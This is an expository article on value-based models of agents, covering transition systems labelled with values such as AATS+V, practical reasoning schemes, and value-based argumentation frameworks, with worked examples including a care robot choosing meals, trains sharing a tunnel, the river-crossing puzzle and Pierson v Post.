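# Representing human values in agent models and deciding by numerical weights

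## What a value is in a model of an agent

Value-based models of agents are formal models of decision-making that explicitly name human values. The designer of such a model lists the values that bear on a decision, such as safety, fairness or wealth, records which available actions serve or harm each one, and derives a choice from that record. The agent may be a person, a court, a robot or a piece of software. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, trace much of this work to the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, whose value-based models of argument first appeared in 2002. Researchers have since applied the approach to court cases, public consultations and agents that assist people at home. Some models make the choice by ranking the values, while others attach a number to each value and add up the results.

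### Pizza or a frozen meal

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues consider a simplified care robot that has to order dinner for an elderly user. The user would most enjoy a pizza, but a frozen meal is healthier. Pizza adds 20 points of what they call desire and takes away 5 points of health, while the frozen meal adds 10 points of each.

For the robot to decide, the designer has to write down which values count (here desire and health) and how each meal affects each of them. The robot still can't choose, because pizza leads by 10 points on desire, the frozen meal leads by 15 on health, and the designer hasn't specified how a point of one compares with a point of the other.

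The simplest way to compare values is to rank them by importance, without specifying how much more important one is than another. A robot that ranks health above desire orders the frozen meal, and one with the opposite ranking orders the pizza. The robot considers only which meal does better on each value, not how much better.

Each of those sizes is an extent, a number that is positive if an outcome promotes a value (makes things better in that respect) and negative if it demotes it. The designer gives each value a weight, and the robot multiplies each extent by the weight of its value and adds up the results. If health and desire have equal weights, the frozen meal wins by 20 points to 15. If desire counts double, the pizza wins by 35 to 30. The choice changes when one point of desire is worth more than one and a half points of health. Weighting assumes that such an exchange rate exists,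 but philosophers who think some values are incommensurable (lack any common unit) deny this.

The robot's choice also depends a good deal on which values the model includes. Toast, which is also on the menu, adds 5 points of desire and takes away 10 of health. It is worse than the frozen meal on both, so a robot that considers only those two values will never serve it. But toast is cheap, and it is the most sustainable meal on offer. Cranefield and colleagues also include wealth and sustainability, and a robot that considers these values may well serve toast to a thrifty user.

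### Values, goals, norms, preferences and utilities

A value is a purpose or standard, such as health, liberty or fairness, by which an agent judges actions and outcomes. A model may attach numbers to a value, but the value is not itself a number. Atkinson and Wyner adopt five features of values from earlier psychological work: values are beliefs about what is desirable, tied to emotion and open to discussion; they motivate people; they apply beyond any particular action or situation; they serve as criteria for judging behaviour and events; and people rank them by importance. Their generality and ranking distinguish values from norms and attitudes.

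A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about, keep or avoid. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, imagine someone who walks into a bar on a hot day and is asked "what do you want?" The customer could truthfully answer "to be happier", "to slake my thirst" or "a pint of lager". Happiness is the value, slaking the thirst is the goal, and the lager is one way of meeting that goal. The links between these levels are not fixed. In a more desperate situation the same drink would serve survival rather than happiness, and people also order lager when they are not thirsty. A value can also outlast a goal. Someone who wants to visit New Orleans may have no wish to live there, so the goal ends on arrival, but the value that made the trip attractive remains.

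Some actions serve a value directly, without first achieving a goal. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a walk around the block to enjoy the sunshine. The walk is worth taking even though the walker ends up back at the front door, having achieved nothing in particular.

A norm is a rule of conduct, such as "do not lie" or "take the tablets before breakfast". It applies to a specific kind of act or situation, and a value such as honesty or health is the reason for having it. Many decisions simply follow norms or long-term goals, so Cranefield and colleagues do not assume that people consult their values every time. But people often choose those norms and goals because of their values, so values still influence these decisions indirectly.

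A preference compares two options, such as pizza over toast. It can stand without a reason, and in some formal models of argument the designer just stipulates which argument is stronger. For Atkinson and Wyner, the advantage of values is that they give such preferences some content. Values also help with new options. A bare preference for pizza over toast is useless when the shop offers soup, but a robot that knows how its user ranks health and enjoyment can rank the soup too, provided somebody has recorded how soup affects each.

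A utility is a number for how good an outcome is overall, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. The totals of 35 and 30 for the two meals were utilities. A value-based model with weights calculates the utility last, after the outcome's effect on each value, so the total alone doesn't show how much each value contributed.

A utility function can include a weight for fairness, so the evidence for treating values as a rival to utility is weaker than it looks. Atkinson and Wyner point to the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game, two experimental games about dividing a sum of money. People who play them do not behave like purely self-interested maximisers of utility, and a model with explicit values captures their behaviour better. This is evidence only against the assumption of pure self-interest. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use utility in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based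 Reasoning* to model an agent whose results depend on what others do.

### Why beliefs and goals are not enough

Many software agents already use beliefs and goals. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, a program stores beliefs about the world, desires (states of affairs to bring about) and intentions (the desires it has committed to). Often several plans would achieve the same goal, so the programmer determines which one the agent chooses by listing the plans in a fixed order or building in a criterion such as saving time.

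Cranefield and colleagues grant that this usually works when all the agent's goals concern one type of situation. But a companion robot has many unrelated tasks, and nothing connects the hand-made orderings for them. In their example, a person trying to lose weight has a birthday. Eating the cake is a reasonable exception, but walking to the shop for it would be better than driving. Health matters to both the eating and the transport, so a designer who has written "health" into the agent once can use it for both decisions.

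An agent's goals can also conflict, and it then needs a way to decide which to give up. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A traveller has to be in London by a quarter past four, and the half past two train would arrive in time, so the traveller decides to take it. Both premises can be true and the decision can still be a bad one, because there may be an earlier, safer train, or something the traveller would rather do than be in London. To decide whether to give up going to London, the traveller has to ask why being there mattered and what purpose the alternative would serve. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, Goals and Values* goes further and replaces the desires of the BDI design with values. The agent then derives its desires from its values and its present situation instead of taking them as fixed, and someone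 who disagrees can challenge the derivation.

Values also help an agent explain its actions. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of why someone had fetched coffee from one place and not another. The explanations differed in whether they mentioned beliefs ("I had no money"), goals ("I wanted coffee") or what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls valuings, which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. People ranked two explanations highest: one that combined a valuing with a belief, and one that compared the options concretely ("better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"). The bare statement that this was the best possible coffee available mostly came last, so a valuing alone was not enough; people wanted the comparison or the circumstances. A second survey, about a software assistant, again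 found that valuings were more strongly associated with higher rankings than any other component. Both surveys measured which explanations people like, not whether those explanations help anyone predict what an agent will do next, which is probably more important for a care robot.

### Audiences and the direction of fit

The approach has two philosophical sources. One is the work of Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman came to argumentation from jurisprudence. In *The New Rhetoric*, they held that an argument's acceptability depends on its audience as well as on the argument itself and the available replies. Perelman later wrote, in a passage Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote, that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". In his view, they differ over which rule applies, which ends count, what the values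 mean and how to read the facts.

In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, Sarah can have a holiday or a new car, so the argument for the car is an objection to the holiday. Sarah accepts that she cannot have both, but she disregards the objection because she prefers the holiday and can make do with her current car. Jeremy loves cars, so he finds the same objection decisive and gives up the holiday. Neither has made a mistake, and repeating the facts would not change either person's mind. In the formal models, an audience is a person or agent characterised by a ranking of values. This is much narrower than Perelman's concept, since his audiences also disagree about rules and facts.

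The other source is the American philosopher John Searle, who used direction of fit to explain why such disagreement can persist even with full information. In *Intention*, Thompson (1998) retells Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes in. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective corrects the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they have to fit the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's list because the world has to fit them.

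There is only one actual world, with one history, so a question of fact has a right answer and enough evidence should settle it. Letting one's values decide it would be wishful thinking. But many futures are possible, and people's actions help to select one. Searle expected rational agents with perfect information to keep disagreeing about which future to choose, since they may hold different values that are all rationally acceptable. Given the same forecasts, one voter may want higher taxes because she values equality above economic growth, and another may oppose them because he values growth more.

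Judges try to fit their decisions to existing law, but where the precedents leave a case open, they also try to fit the law to what they think it should be. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that almost a fifth of US Supreme Court cases between 2000 and 2018 were decided five to four, and nobody considers the four dissenters irrational.

Searle's argument allows for disagreement about values, but it does not show that all rankings are equally good, and it does not cleanly separate factual disputes from evaluative ones. In *States, Goals and Values*, Mary and Jane are each offered a better-paid job in Australia, which would mean leaving a partner in Britain. They have the same values and may even rank them alike. Jane goes because success will make her happy, while Mary stays because separation will make her miserable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat this as a difference over what promotes happiness,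 and explain that Jane expects to cope with a long-distance relationship while Mary does not. But Jane's expectation is a forecast, and she could find after a year in Australia that she was wrong. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to leave such a judgement to the agent or check it against the evidence.

### Where the lists of values come from

Some designers take a list of values from psychology, usually from Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere share the same basic values but prioritize them differently. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones, such as achievement and benevolence, conflict. This is more useful to a designer than a bare list because it predicts which values will conflict. Schwartz also measured how important each value is to people. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and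 d'Inverno, 2024) describes his scale, on which people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives from −1 (they oppose it) through 0 (it does not matter to them) to 7. A researcher can keep these ratings as numbers or use only their order. Bench-Capon has instead used Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from bodily needs and safety up to esteem and self-fulfilment.

General lists of values often fit a particular problem badly, though, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that lists made for one problem remain common. Sometimes an institution supplies the list. Osman and d'Inverno, for example, work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, whose four values are beneficence, non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. In other projects, the list comes from conversations with the people affected. Fairness came up this way in design meetings for uHelp,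 an app for finding help with everyday tasks.

The same value can mean different things to different groups. A group of single mothers who discussed the uHelp app took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody keeps asking for help without ever offering it. In a community that supports older people, this rule would have condemned the members the volunteers were there to help, so fairness came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both groups could give fairness the highest possible score and still need the app to do different things.

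## Attaching values to the transitions between states

After listing the values, a designer has to connect them to the agent's possible actions. Bench-Capon and his colleagues usually do this with a state transition diagram, in which points stand for possible states of the modelled world and arrows for the steps between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, put the values on the arrows. The resulting structure is called an action-based alternating transition system with values (AATS+V). The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek devised the version without values, the AATS, in 2005 to study norms in groups of agents.

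### Building the model

In Wooldridge and van der Hoek's example, two trains, one eastbound and one westbound, run on separate circular tracks that pass through the same narrow tunnel. If both trains are in the tunnel at once, they crash.

The designer begins with a set Φ of basic facts, each of which can be true or false. Here there are six, because each of the two trains can be away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it. A state is one complete way for things to be, Q is the set of all states, and a function π gives the facts that are true in each state. Since each train has three possible positions, there are nine states. In the initial state, q0, both trains are away.

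The model also includes a set of agents, Ag, and a set of actions, Ac_i, for each agent i. Each train can move or idle. A precondition function, ρ, gives the states in which each action is possible. For instance, neither train can move again after a crash.

A joint action consists of one action by each agent, all performed at the same time, whether or not the agents cooperate. The two trains have four joint actions: both move, both idle, only the first moves, or only the second moves. The transition function τ takes a state q and a joint action j and returns the single state τ(q, j) that follows, or no state if j is impossible in q.

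Nothing so far makes one state better than another. For that, the designer adds a set of values V and a labelling function:

δ : Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}

The function takes the state before, the state after and a value. It returns a plus if the transition promotes the value, a minus if the transition demotes it and an equals sign otherwise. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's treatment of the tunnel, each train has two values, progress and safety. Moving promotes progress, and a crash demotes safety. If both trains are waiting and only the eastbound one moves, the transition has a plus for that train's progress and an equals sign for its safety. If both move, they crash, so the transition has a plus for progress and a minus for safety.

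Two agents may draw different diagrams of the same situation. In the 2007 version, each agent has its own set of values, which may overlap with other agents' sets. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later describe the whole diagram as the view of the reasoning agent, whose beliefs about cause and effect determine the arrows and whose values determine the labels.

### Why one agent cannot pick an arrow

The eastbound train can only decide whether to move, and the westbound train's decision determines whether the safe transition or the crash follows, so the arrows stand for joint actions. Classic planning systems such as STRIPS model the actions of a single agent, which works if nobody else can interfere.

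So the eastbound train can't decide what to do from the labels alone. It also has to predict what the other train will do, and the AATS+V contains no probabilities for that. If both trains rank safety above progress, each stays out of the tunnel in case the other enters, and they wait forever.

A designer can represent luck in the same way. In a model of road safety policy, Atkinson and Bench-Capon include the government, the motorists and a third "agent" called Nature. The government can install speed cameras, but the motorists decide whether to slow down, and Nature's move determines whether fatal accidents decrease. Installing cameras is therefore part of several joint actions. Only one of them saves lives, but all of them demote freedom because the cameras intrude on privacy.

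### The farmer, the dog, the chicken and the seeds

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the labels with an old puzzle. A farmer has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds only the farmer and one possession. The dog will eat the chicken if the farmer leaves them together, and the chicken will eat the seeds if it is left with them.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's farmer looks only at the labels on the next move, although teachers of artificial intelligence often use this puzzle to illustrate search, in which a program tries out sequences of moves until one works. Losing the chicken or the seeds demotes the value of having them. Taking a possession to the far bank promotes progress. Repeating an earlier state demotes progress, and bringing a possession back demotes it to a lesser extent, which the model treats as a separate value. Travelling with the dog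 promotes friendship, since the farmer brought the dog along for company. The ranking puts the chicken and the seeds first, then progress, then the lesser kind of progress, then friendship.

| Crossing | Move | Labels | What is wrong with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the chicken over | + progress | Any other crossing loses a possession; waiting repeats a state |
| 2 | Row back alone | neutral | Bringing the chicken back, or waiting, repeats a state |
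| 3 | Take the dog over | + progress, + friendship | Taking the seeds promotes progress only |
| 4 | Bring the chicken back | − lesser progress | Rowing alone loses the chicken; bringing the dog back, or waiting, repeats a state |
| 5 | Take the seeds over | + progress | Rowing alone loses the seeds; taking the chicken, or waiting, repeats a state |
| 6 | Row back alone | neutral | Bringing the dog back demotes lesser progress, which outranks friendship |
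| 7 | Take the chicken over | + progress | Rowing alone, or waiting, repeats a state |

The puzzle has two standard solutions, which differ in whether the farmer takes the dog or the seeds on the third crossing. A search program has no basis for choosing between them, but the farmer enjoys the dog's company and so takes the dog.

This works largely because of how the designers defined progress. "Don't repeat a state" is standard advice for a search program, and here it is part of the progress the farmer is supposed to value. The smaller penalty for bringing a possession back also draws on knowledge of how such puzzles are solved. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify it by saying that a backward step into a new state might be on the way to a solution. If a backward step into a new state carried the same penalty as one into a repeated state, the farmer would have no reason to bring the chicken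 back at the fourth crossing, and would do better to bring back the dog for its company.

The solution is just as sensitive to the ranking, and swapping the two least important items is enough to spoil it. If friendship ranked above the lesser kind of progress, the farmer would bring the dog back at the sixth crossing and then take the chicken over. After that, every available move would either lose a possession or repeat a state.

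The example also doesn't fit the formal definition of δ, which takes only the state before and the state after, because whether a move repeats a state depends on where the farmer has already been. To fit the definition, the designer would have to include the farmer's past in each state, which would multiply the number of states. The model also assumes that the animals always eat when they can, so each choice by the farmer has a single known result, unlike in the example of the trains in the tunnel.

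Labels on the next move can mislead. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a chess player who can force a draw at once. A safe alternative keeps the draw available and wins if the opponent makes a mistake, while an adventurous one could end in victory or defeat. The immediate draw saves time. The adventurous move takes time but brings excitement, and the safe move takes time and brings nothing. A player who reads only these labels would never play the safe move, although it is the only one that offers a chance of winning with no risk of losing. Looking one move further ahead corrects this, but it requires the searching that the farmer could avoid.

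### Actions with a value of their own

Another limitation of the original labelling function is that it takes only two states, so it gives the same labels to every joint action that leads from one to the other. Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate the problem with a traveller waiting on a railway platform with a novel and a student's draft thesis. Reading the novel promotes enjoyment and reading the thesis promotes duty. If no train comes, both choices lead to the same state, with the traveller still on the platform.

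The designer could tell the two apart by adding facts such as "has read chapter one of the novel". The number of states would then grow quickly, and the enjoyment would be attached to having read the chapter, when what the traveller enjoys is reading it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson instead divide each transition into two halves, one from the state to the event and one from the event to the next state, and allow labels on either half. Reading the novel gets its plus on the first half, and catching the train gets a plus for punctuality on the second.

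*Taking the Long View* has a simpler remedy. It keeps δ and adds a second function, ε : J × V → {+, −, =}, where J is the set of joint actions. Suppose Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. Whether Tom fishes while Dick does nothing or the reverse, they end up in the same state, with the same fish. δ therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, but ε gives a plus for pleasure only when Tom does the fishing.

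Atkinson and Bench-Capon afterwards merged the two functions into one:

δ : Q × Q × J × V → {+, −, =}

The merged function is more flexible than ε because it can vary an action's effect on a value with the circumstances. A designer can give Tom's fishing a plus for pleasure on a sunny afternoon and a minus in a storm, whereas under ε it promotes pleasure in both.

### Labels on states, single facts or whole plans

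Atkinson and Bench-Capon object to attaching values to states because reaching a state in which one has $100 promotes wealth only for somebody who had less than $100 before. Attaching values to states would be simpler than attaching them to transitions, since a state could count as wealthy or safe, and an agent would try to reach the states that satisfy its values. Jieting Luo and colleagues did this in 2019, treating a value as a formula that is true or false of a state.

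A designer could answer that objection by giving each state a score for wealth and comparing the scores before and after. The walk around the block is a harder case because it ends in the state where it began, so any rise in the score on the way out has to be cancelled on the way home. If the transitions are labelled instead, every step of the walk can promote enjoyment. The drawback is that a careless designer can also put a plus for wealth on every transition in a loop, even when the agent ends with the same $100 it started with.

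*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) instead attaches values to single facts, which an agent accepts or rejects by comparing their values with its own thresholds. This makes it much clearer what the agent is responding to. But the model evaluates only consequences, so it would evaluate Tom's fishing and Dick's fishing the same way unless the designer made "Tom has been fishing" a separate fact.

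An agent often has to choose a whole plan, so it needs to know how that plan affects its values. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) uses modal logic to determine this, here ordinary logic with an added operator for the results of actions. The formula □α p means that p is true after action α, so □α □β p means that p is true after α and then β. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes the agent's goal true. It promotes a value if at least one step has a plus for that value, and demotes the value if at least one step has a minus.

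In their example, a robot can take one of three routes to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. The first cuts through a neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy. The other two start on the ordinary path, which promotes privacy. One of these then crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes the robot's safety. The other uses the crosswalk, which promotes safety, but then leads through water, which demotes the robot's good condition. The robot ranks safety first, good condition second and privacy last, so it chooses the crosswalk route.

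Any step of a plan can promote a value here, whereas in Bench-Capon and Atkinson's model with the divided transitions, a sequence of actions promotes a value only if its last step does. Under that rule, the robot's wet route would not promote safety, because the robot uses the crosswalk before it reaches the water.

Luo and colleagues' rule is still crude. It treats a plan with five dangerous crossings and one safe crossing the same as a plan with five safe crossings and one dangerous one, because both plans promote and demote safety. Their system also has only one agent, and crossing away from the crosswalk gets a minus for safety whatever the traffic is doing. In an AATS+V, the drivers could be agents too, and the minus could apply only to joint actions in which a driver fails to stop.

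### What a plus sign leaves out

Wyner and colleagues object that the AATS+V applies its labels to whole states, each made up of many facts, so it is unclear which fact promotes the value. For example, if Mary and Jane took their jobs in Australia, both would become rich and famous, and both would live apart from their partners. If the designer marks Jane's move with a plus for happiness, nobody can tell which of these changes is supposed to make her happy.

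In *States, Goals and Values* (2016), Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that values in their original model were "simply labels on transitions, without any justification". They replace the labelling function with a set of rules. Each rule names a value and a goal, and derives a plus or a minus from whether the goal holds before and after the transition. If no rule applies, the transition is neutral. Goals can also be defined in terms of other conditions. For example, a crash means that both trains are in the tunnel, and success means being rich and famous. Jane's rule gives happiness a plus when she is successful after the transition, while Mary's gives it a minus when she has a partner and they end up in different countries.

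The rules give Mary and Jane specific claims to dispute. Mary can ask whether Jane will be happy so far from her partner, and Jane can ask whether Mary will regret giving up the chance of success. But if each accepts the other's rule, the move to Australia both promotes and demotes happiness, and they need to decide which rule takes priority. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain, could decide this, in which case both women would stay in Britain.

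The rules don't help determine the size of an effect. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers a share of a sum of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that money promotes its value to different degrees, but their diagram gives the second player's money the same plus whether that player accepts half of the sum or a tiny share. They treat equality and generosity as all or nothing, in generosity's case because its influence in experiments does not seem to grow with the amount given. So a single scale of degrees might not suit every value. *Taking the Long View* mentions in a footnote that the labelling functions could return numbers, which the models with weights need.

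Wyner and colleagues object that an AATS+V cannot express that a value has already reached a satisfactory level. They note that one beer can promote happiness while eight beers lead to a hangover.

The 2016 rules can express this by distinguishing two attitudes to a value, and an agent can take a different attitude to each of its values. A maximiser always wants more, so any increase gets a plus and any decrease a minus. A satisficer has a threshold. An increase gets a plus only if the agent is currently below the threshold, and a decrease gets a minus only if it takes the agent below it. For a drinker who is satisfied after one beer, the second is neutral. The hangover needs a separate rule, because the satisficer's rule treats further beers as neutral rather than harmful.

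Wyner and colleagues know of this mechanism but call it very complex, and say that it is still hard to represent a value that needs no further promotion. The second complaint seems mistaken, since a satisficer's rule stops giving a plus at that point. The complaint about complexity is fairer. An agent may maximise or satisfice each value, so two values and two ways to rank them already produce eight kinds of agent. The designer also has to find a threshold for every value that an agent satisfices.

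Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through all eight for employees choosing between money and leisure. A worker might earn 10 an hour for eight hours, be content with 80 a day, and want as much leisure as possible beyond that. If an employer who needs overtime raises the rate to 12, seven hours bring in 84, so the worker will either change nothing or work less. If the employer cuts the rate to 8 instead, the day's pay falls to 64, and the worker will accept two extra hours to get back to 80. Whether the worker ranks money above leisure makes no difference in either case, and would matter only if the pay were still below 80 after the overtime.

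## Choosing by argument and a ranking of values

An action in an AATS+V can be labelled as promoting one value and demoting another, so the labels alone don't determine what the agent should do. Value-based argumentation treats each label as a reason for or against acting. The agent collects these arguments, works out which ones conflict, and uses its ranking of values to resolve the conflicts.

### The practical reasoning scheme

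The philosopher Douglas Walton analysed everyday reasoning into argumentation schemes, which are patterns of argument whose conclusions people may accept provisionally if they can answer a list of critical questions. In one of Walton's schemes, an agent has a goal and some action would be sufficient to achieve it, so the agent ought to do the action. One critical question is whether the agent could achieve the goal in another way. Often it could, and the scheme then gives no basis for choosing between the two.

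Atkinson and Bench-Capon provide that basis by adding a value. In their scheme, an agent in circumstances R should do action A, which leads to new circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and G promotes value V. In the road safety model, for example, many motorists are speeding and too many people are dying on the roads (R), so the government should install speed cameras (A). Motorists will then obey the limits and fewer people will die, but the cameras will also intrude on privacy (S). The goal is an acceptable number of deaths (G), and the value is life (V).

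Seventeen critical questions accompany the scheme, and they fall into five groups.

| What the objection challenges | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, and the links from action to value | 1–4 | Are many motorists really speeding? |
| The choice of this action over another | 5–7 | Could the government save lives by educating motorists instead? |
| Side effects and other values | 8–11 | Do the cameras demote freedom? |
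| Whether the parts of the argument are possible or legitimate | 12–16 | Could the government install that many cameras? |
| What other agents will do | 17 | Will motorists slow down? |

PARMENIDES, a software tool for public consultations, presented government policies in this form and let people object to one part at a time. Officials reading the responses could distinguish people who doubted that a policy would work from those who rejected its aims.

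A program can check many of the questions against an AATS+V. The objection about freedom holds if the transition has a minus for that value. The objection about motorists holds if installing cameras belongs to two joint actions, j and j′, that lead to different states, so that τ(q, j) ≠ τ(q, j′). (A later version of the approach handles how likely each state is, with arguments built on expected utility.) But questions 12 to 16 challenge the model itself. In formal terms, the sixteenth is the objection that V isn't in the set of values, and any argument that a program derives from its own model would pass that test. Such objections have to come from somebody with a different model.

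### Arguments, attacks and defeats

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate arguments without looking at their content. A Dung framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" lists which argument attacks which.

*Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, gives an example. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson intercepted it, killed it with a fence rail and carried it off. Two arguments, M and O, attack each other. M is that pursuit alone doesn't make an animal yours, since this rule keeps the law clear. O is that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, since this rule protects the useful activity of hunting vermin.

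A set of arguments defends an argument if members of the set attack every attacker of that argument. The set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends every member. An acceptable set, which Dung calls a preferred extension, is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. The fox case has two acceptable sets, one containing M and the other containing O. Both positions are tenable, and Dung's framework gives a judge no reason to prefer either.

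Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework adds three things: a set of values V, a function val that gives each argument the value it promotes, and a set P of audiences, each with its own ranking of V. An attack now has to succeed before it counts, and a successful attack is a defeat:

A defeats B for audience a if A attacks B and a does not rank val(B) above val(A).

An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. The majority in *Pierson v Post* ranked clarity above useful activity, so O's attack on M failed, M defeated O, and Pierson kept the fox. The minority opinion relied on the usefulness of hunting vermin. *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon, 2024) also traces split court decisions to differences in the judges' values.

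To rule out wishful thinking, factual arguments get a special value, truth, which every audience has to rank first.

Suppose the evidence does show that motorists will slow down and that this will save lives. The government then has arguments for cameras and for education, each based on life or on compliance with the law. One counterargument is that cameras demote freedom, and another is that education demotes the budget. If the government ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, the budget argument defeats both arguments for education. The freedom argument's attack on the life argument for cameras fails because life ranks above freedom, so the government installs cameras.

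Nothing defeats the freedom argument, though, so it stays in the acceptable set beside the argument for cameras. Atkinson and Bench-Capon want this result, since the government admits that the cameras intrude on privacy and accepts the intrusion to save lives. Some other formal systems let an argument that resists an attack also defeat the attacking argument, so they cannot distinguish a refuted objection from an overridden one.

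A government that ranks budget first, freedom second and life third does nothing, because it cannot afford any way of saving lives that respects privacy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that a government with the order freedom, budget, life, compliance would choose education. This looks like a mistake, because budget still outranks life and the cost argument would therefore defeat the case for education. To choose education, the government has to rank freedom above life and life above budget.

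### Why an audience gets one answer

If every cycle of attacks involves at least two values, and the audience ranks all the values, then that audience has exactly one acceptable set, which is not empty.

The first step is to delete every attack that fails for the audience, which leaves no cycles. Every cycle of attacks in the original framework involves at least two values, so at some point in it an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, so deleting it breaks the cycle.

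Second, in a finite framework without cycles, at least one argument has no attacker. Otherwise one could go back from attacker to attacker forever, which in a finite framework would mean reaching some argument twice, and that would be a cycle. Every acceptable set has to include the arguments that have no attackers and exclude the arguments they defeat. Once the defeated arguments are removed, any argument that has lost all its attackers must be included too. This process repeats until every argument has been included or excluded. Each step is forced, so there is only one acceptable set, and it is not empty because it contains the arguments that had no attackers at the start.

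The road safety model shows why the theorem excludes cycles within one value. A government that ranks life above both freedom and budget has one argument for cameras and one for education, both based on life, and each defeats the other. The government again faces a dilemma, with two acceptable sets. Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education because it avoids overriding the privacy objection. But education requires overriding the cost objection, so this tie-break in effect ranks freedom above budget.

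An incomplete ranking causes the same problem. A judge with no view on whether clarity matters more than useful activity still faces the original choice between M and O, because an attack succeeds whenever the audience has no preference between the two values.

### Surviving every ranking

Some arguments are acceptable however the audience ranks the values. *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, by Modgil and Bench-Capon, uses a cycle of three arguments, here called L, P1 and P2. L promotes life, while P1 and P2 promote property. P1 attacks L, P2 attacks P1, and L attacks P2. In a Dung framework without values, the only acceptable set is empty because no argument in the cycle can be defended without a conflict.

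| Ranking | Attack that fails | Acceptable set | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life above property | P1 on L | L and P1 | P2 |
| Property above life | L on P2 | L and P2 | P1 |

If life ranks first, P1 does not defeat L. If property ranks first, L does not defeat P2, so P2 defeats P1, the only argument that attacks L. Two people who disagree about the ranking should therefore both accept L, for different reasons.

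Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, calls an argument like L objectively acceptable and calls P1 and P2 subjectively acceptable, because each is accepted under one of the rankings. An argument with attackers can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. If every argument has its own value, some audience will rank the attacker's value above both the target's value and the values of any arguments that could defeat the attacker.

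For a single audience, a computer can find the acceptable set quickly, in a number of steps proportional to the number of attacks. Finding out whether any audience would accept a given argument is much harder. Four values have 24 possible rankings, and ten have 3,628,800. Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved in 2004 that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed ranking quickly, but no known method finds a suitable one in polynomial time in every case. Deciding whether all audiences would accept the argument is coNP-complete, meaning that a single ranking under which the argument fails is enough to show that the answer is no. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, often two, which would make the difficulty less important in practice. Dunne later identified a large class of frameworks for which both questions are easy.

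### Arguing about the ranking

So far, each audience has had a fixed ranking of values before the argument starts. Searle thought this unrealistic, because people usually work out what matters most to them while they are deciding what to do. Modgil and Bench-Capon therefore let agents argue about the ranking too.

In one framework, an argument can attack an attack. For example, the BBC forecasts sunshine for London and CNN forecasts rain, so each forecast attacks the other. Someone says that the BBC is more trustworthy, which attacks the rain forecast's attack on the sunshine forecast rather than the rain forecast itself. Someone else replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and that statistics are a better guide than instinct. This last argument settles which source to trust, so the group should expect rain.

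Rankings of values work the same way. The argument "life outranks property" attacks every attack that a property argument makes on a life argument. "Property outranks life" does the reverse, and the two rankings attack each other. Another argument about which audience is deciding can break the tie, and people can then argue about whether that is the right audience.

Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that an ordinary Dung framework can represent all this. Where A attacks B, they add two arguments, "A does not hold" and "A defeats B". A attacks "A does not hold", which attacks "A defeats B", which attacks B. An argument about the ranking can then attack "A defeats B" as it would any other argument. The original arguments keep the same status in the translated framework, so methods designed for Dung frameworks work without change. Comparing every pair among ten values requires 90 extra arguments,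 while giving every possible audience its own argument would require 3.6 million.

The translation also improves the formal games in which one player defends an argument and another attacks it. In earlier games, a player defending L against P1 had to declare that life outranks property, even though L survives under either ranking. In the new game, the defender can win without committing to a ranking. The defender first declares that life outranks property. When the opponent replies that property outranks life, the defender withdraws the declaration and uses P2 to attack P1. The opponent would need L to defeat P2, but L defeats P2 only if life outranks property, which the opponent has just denied.

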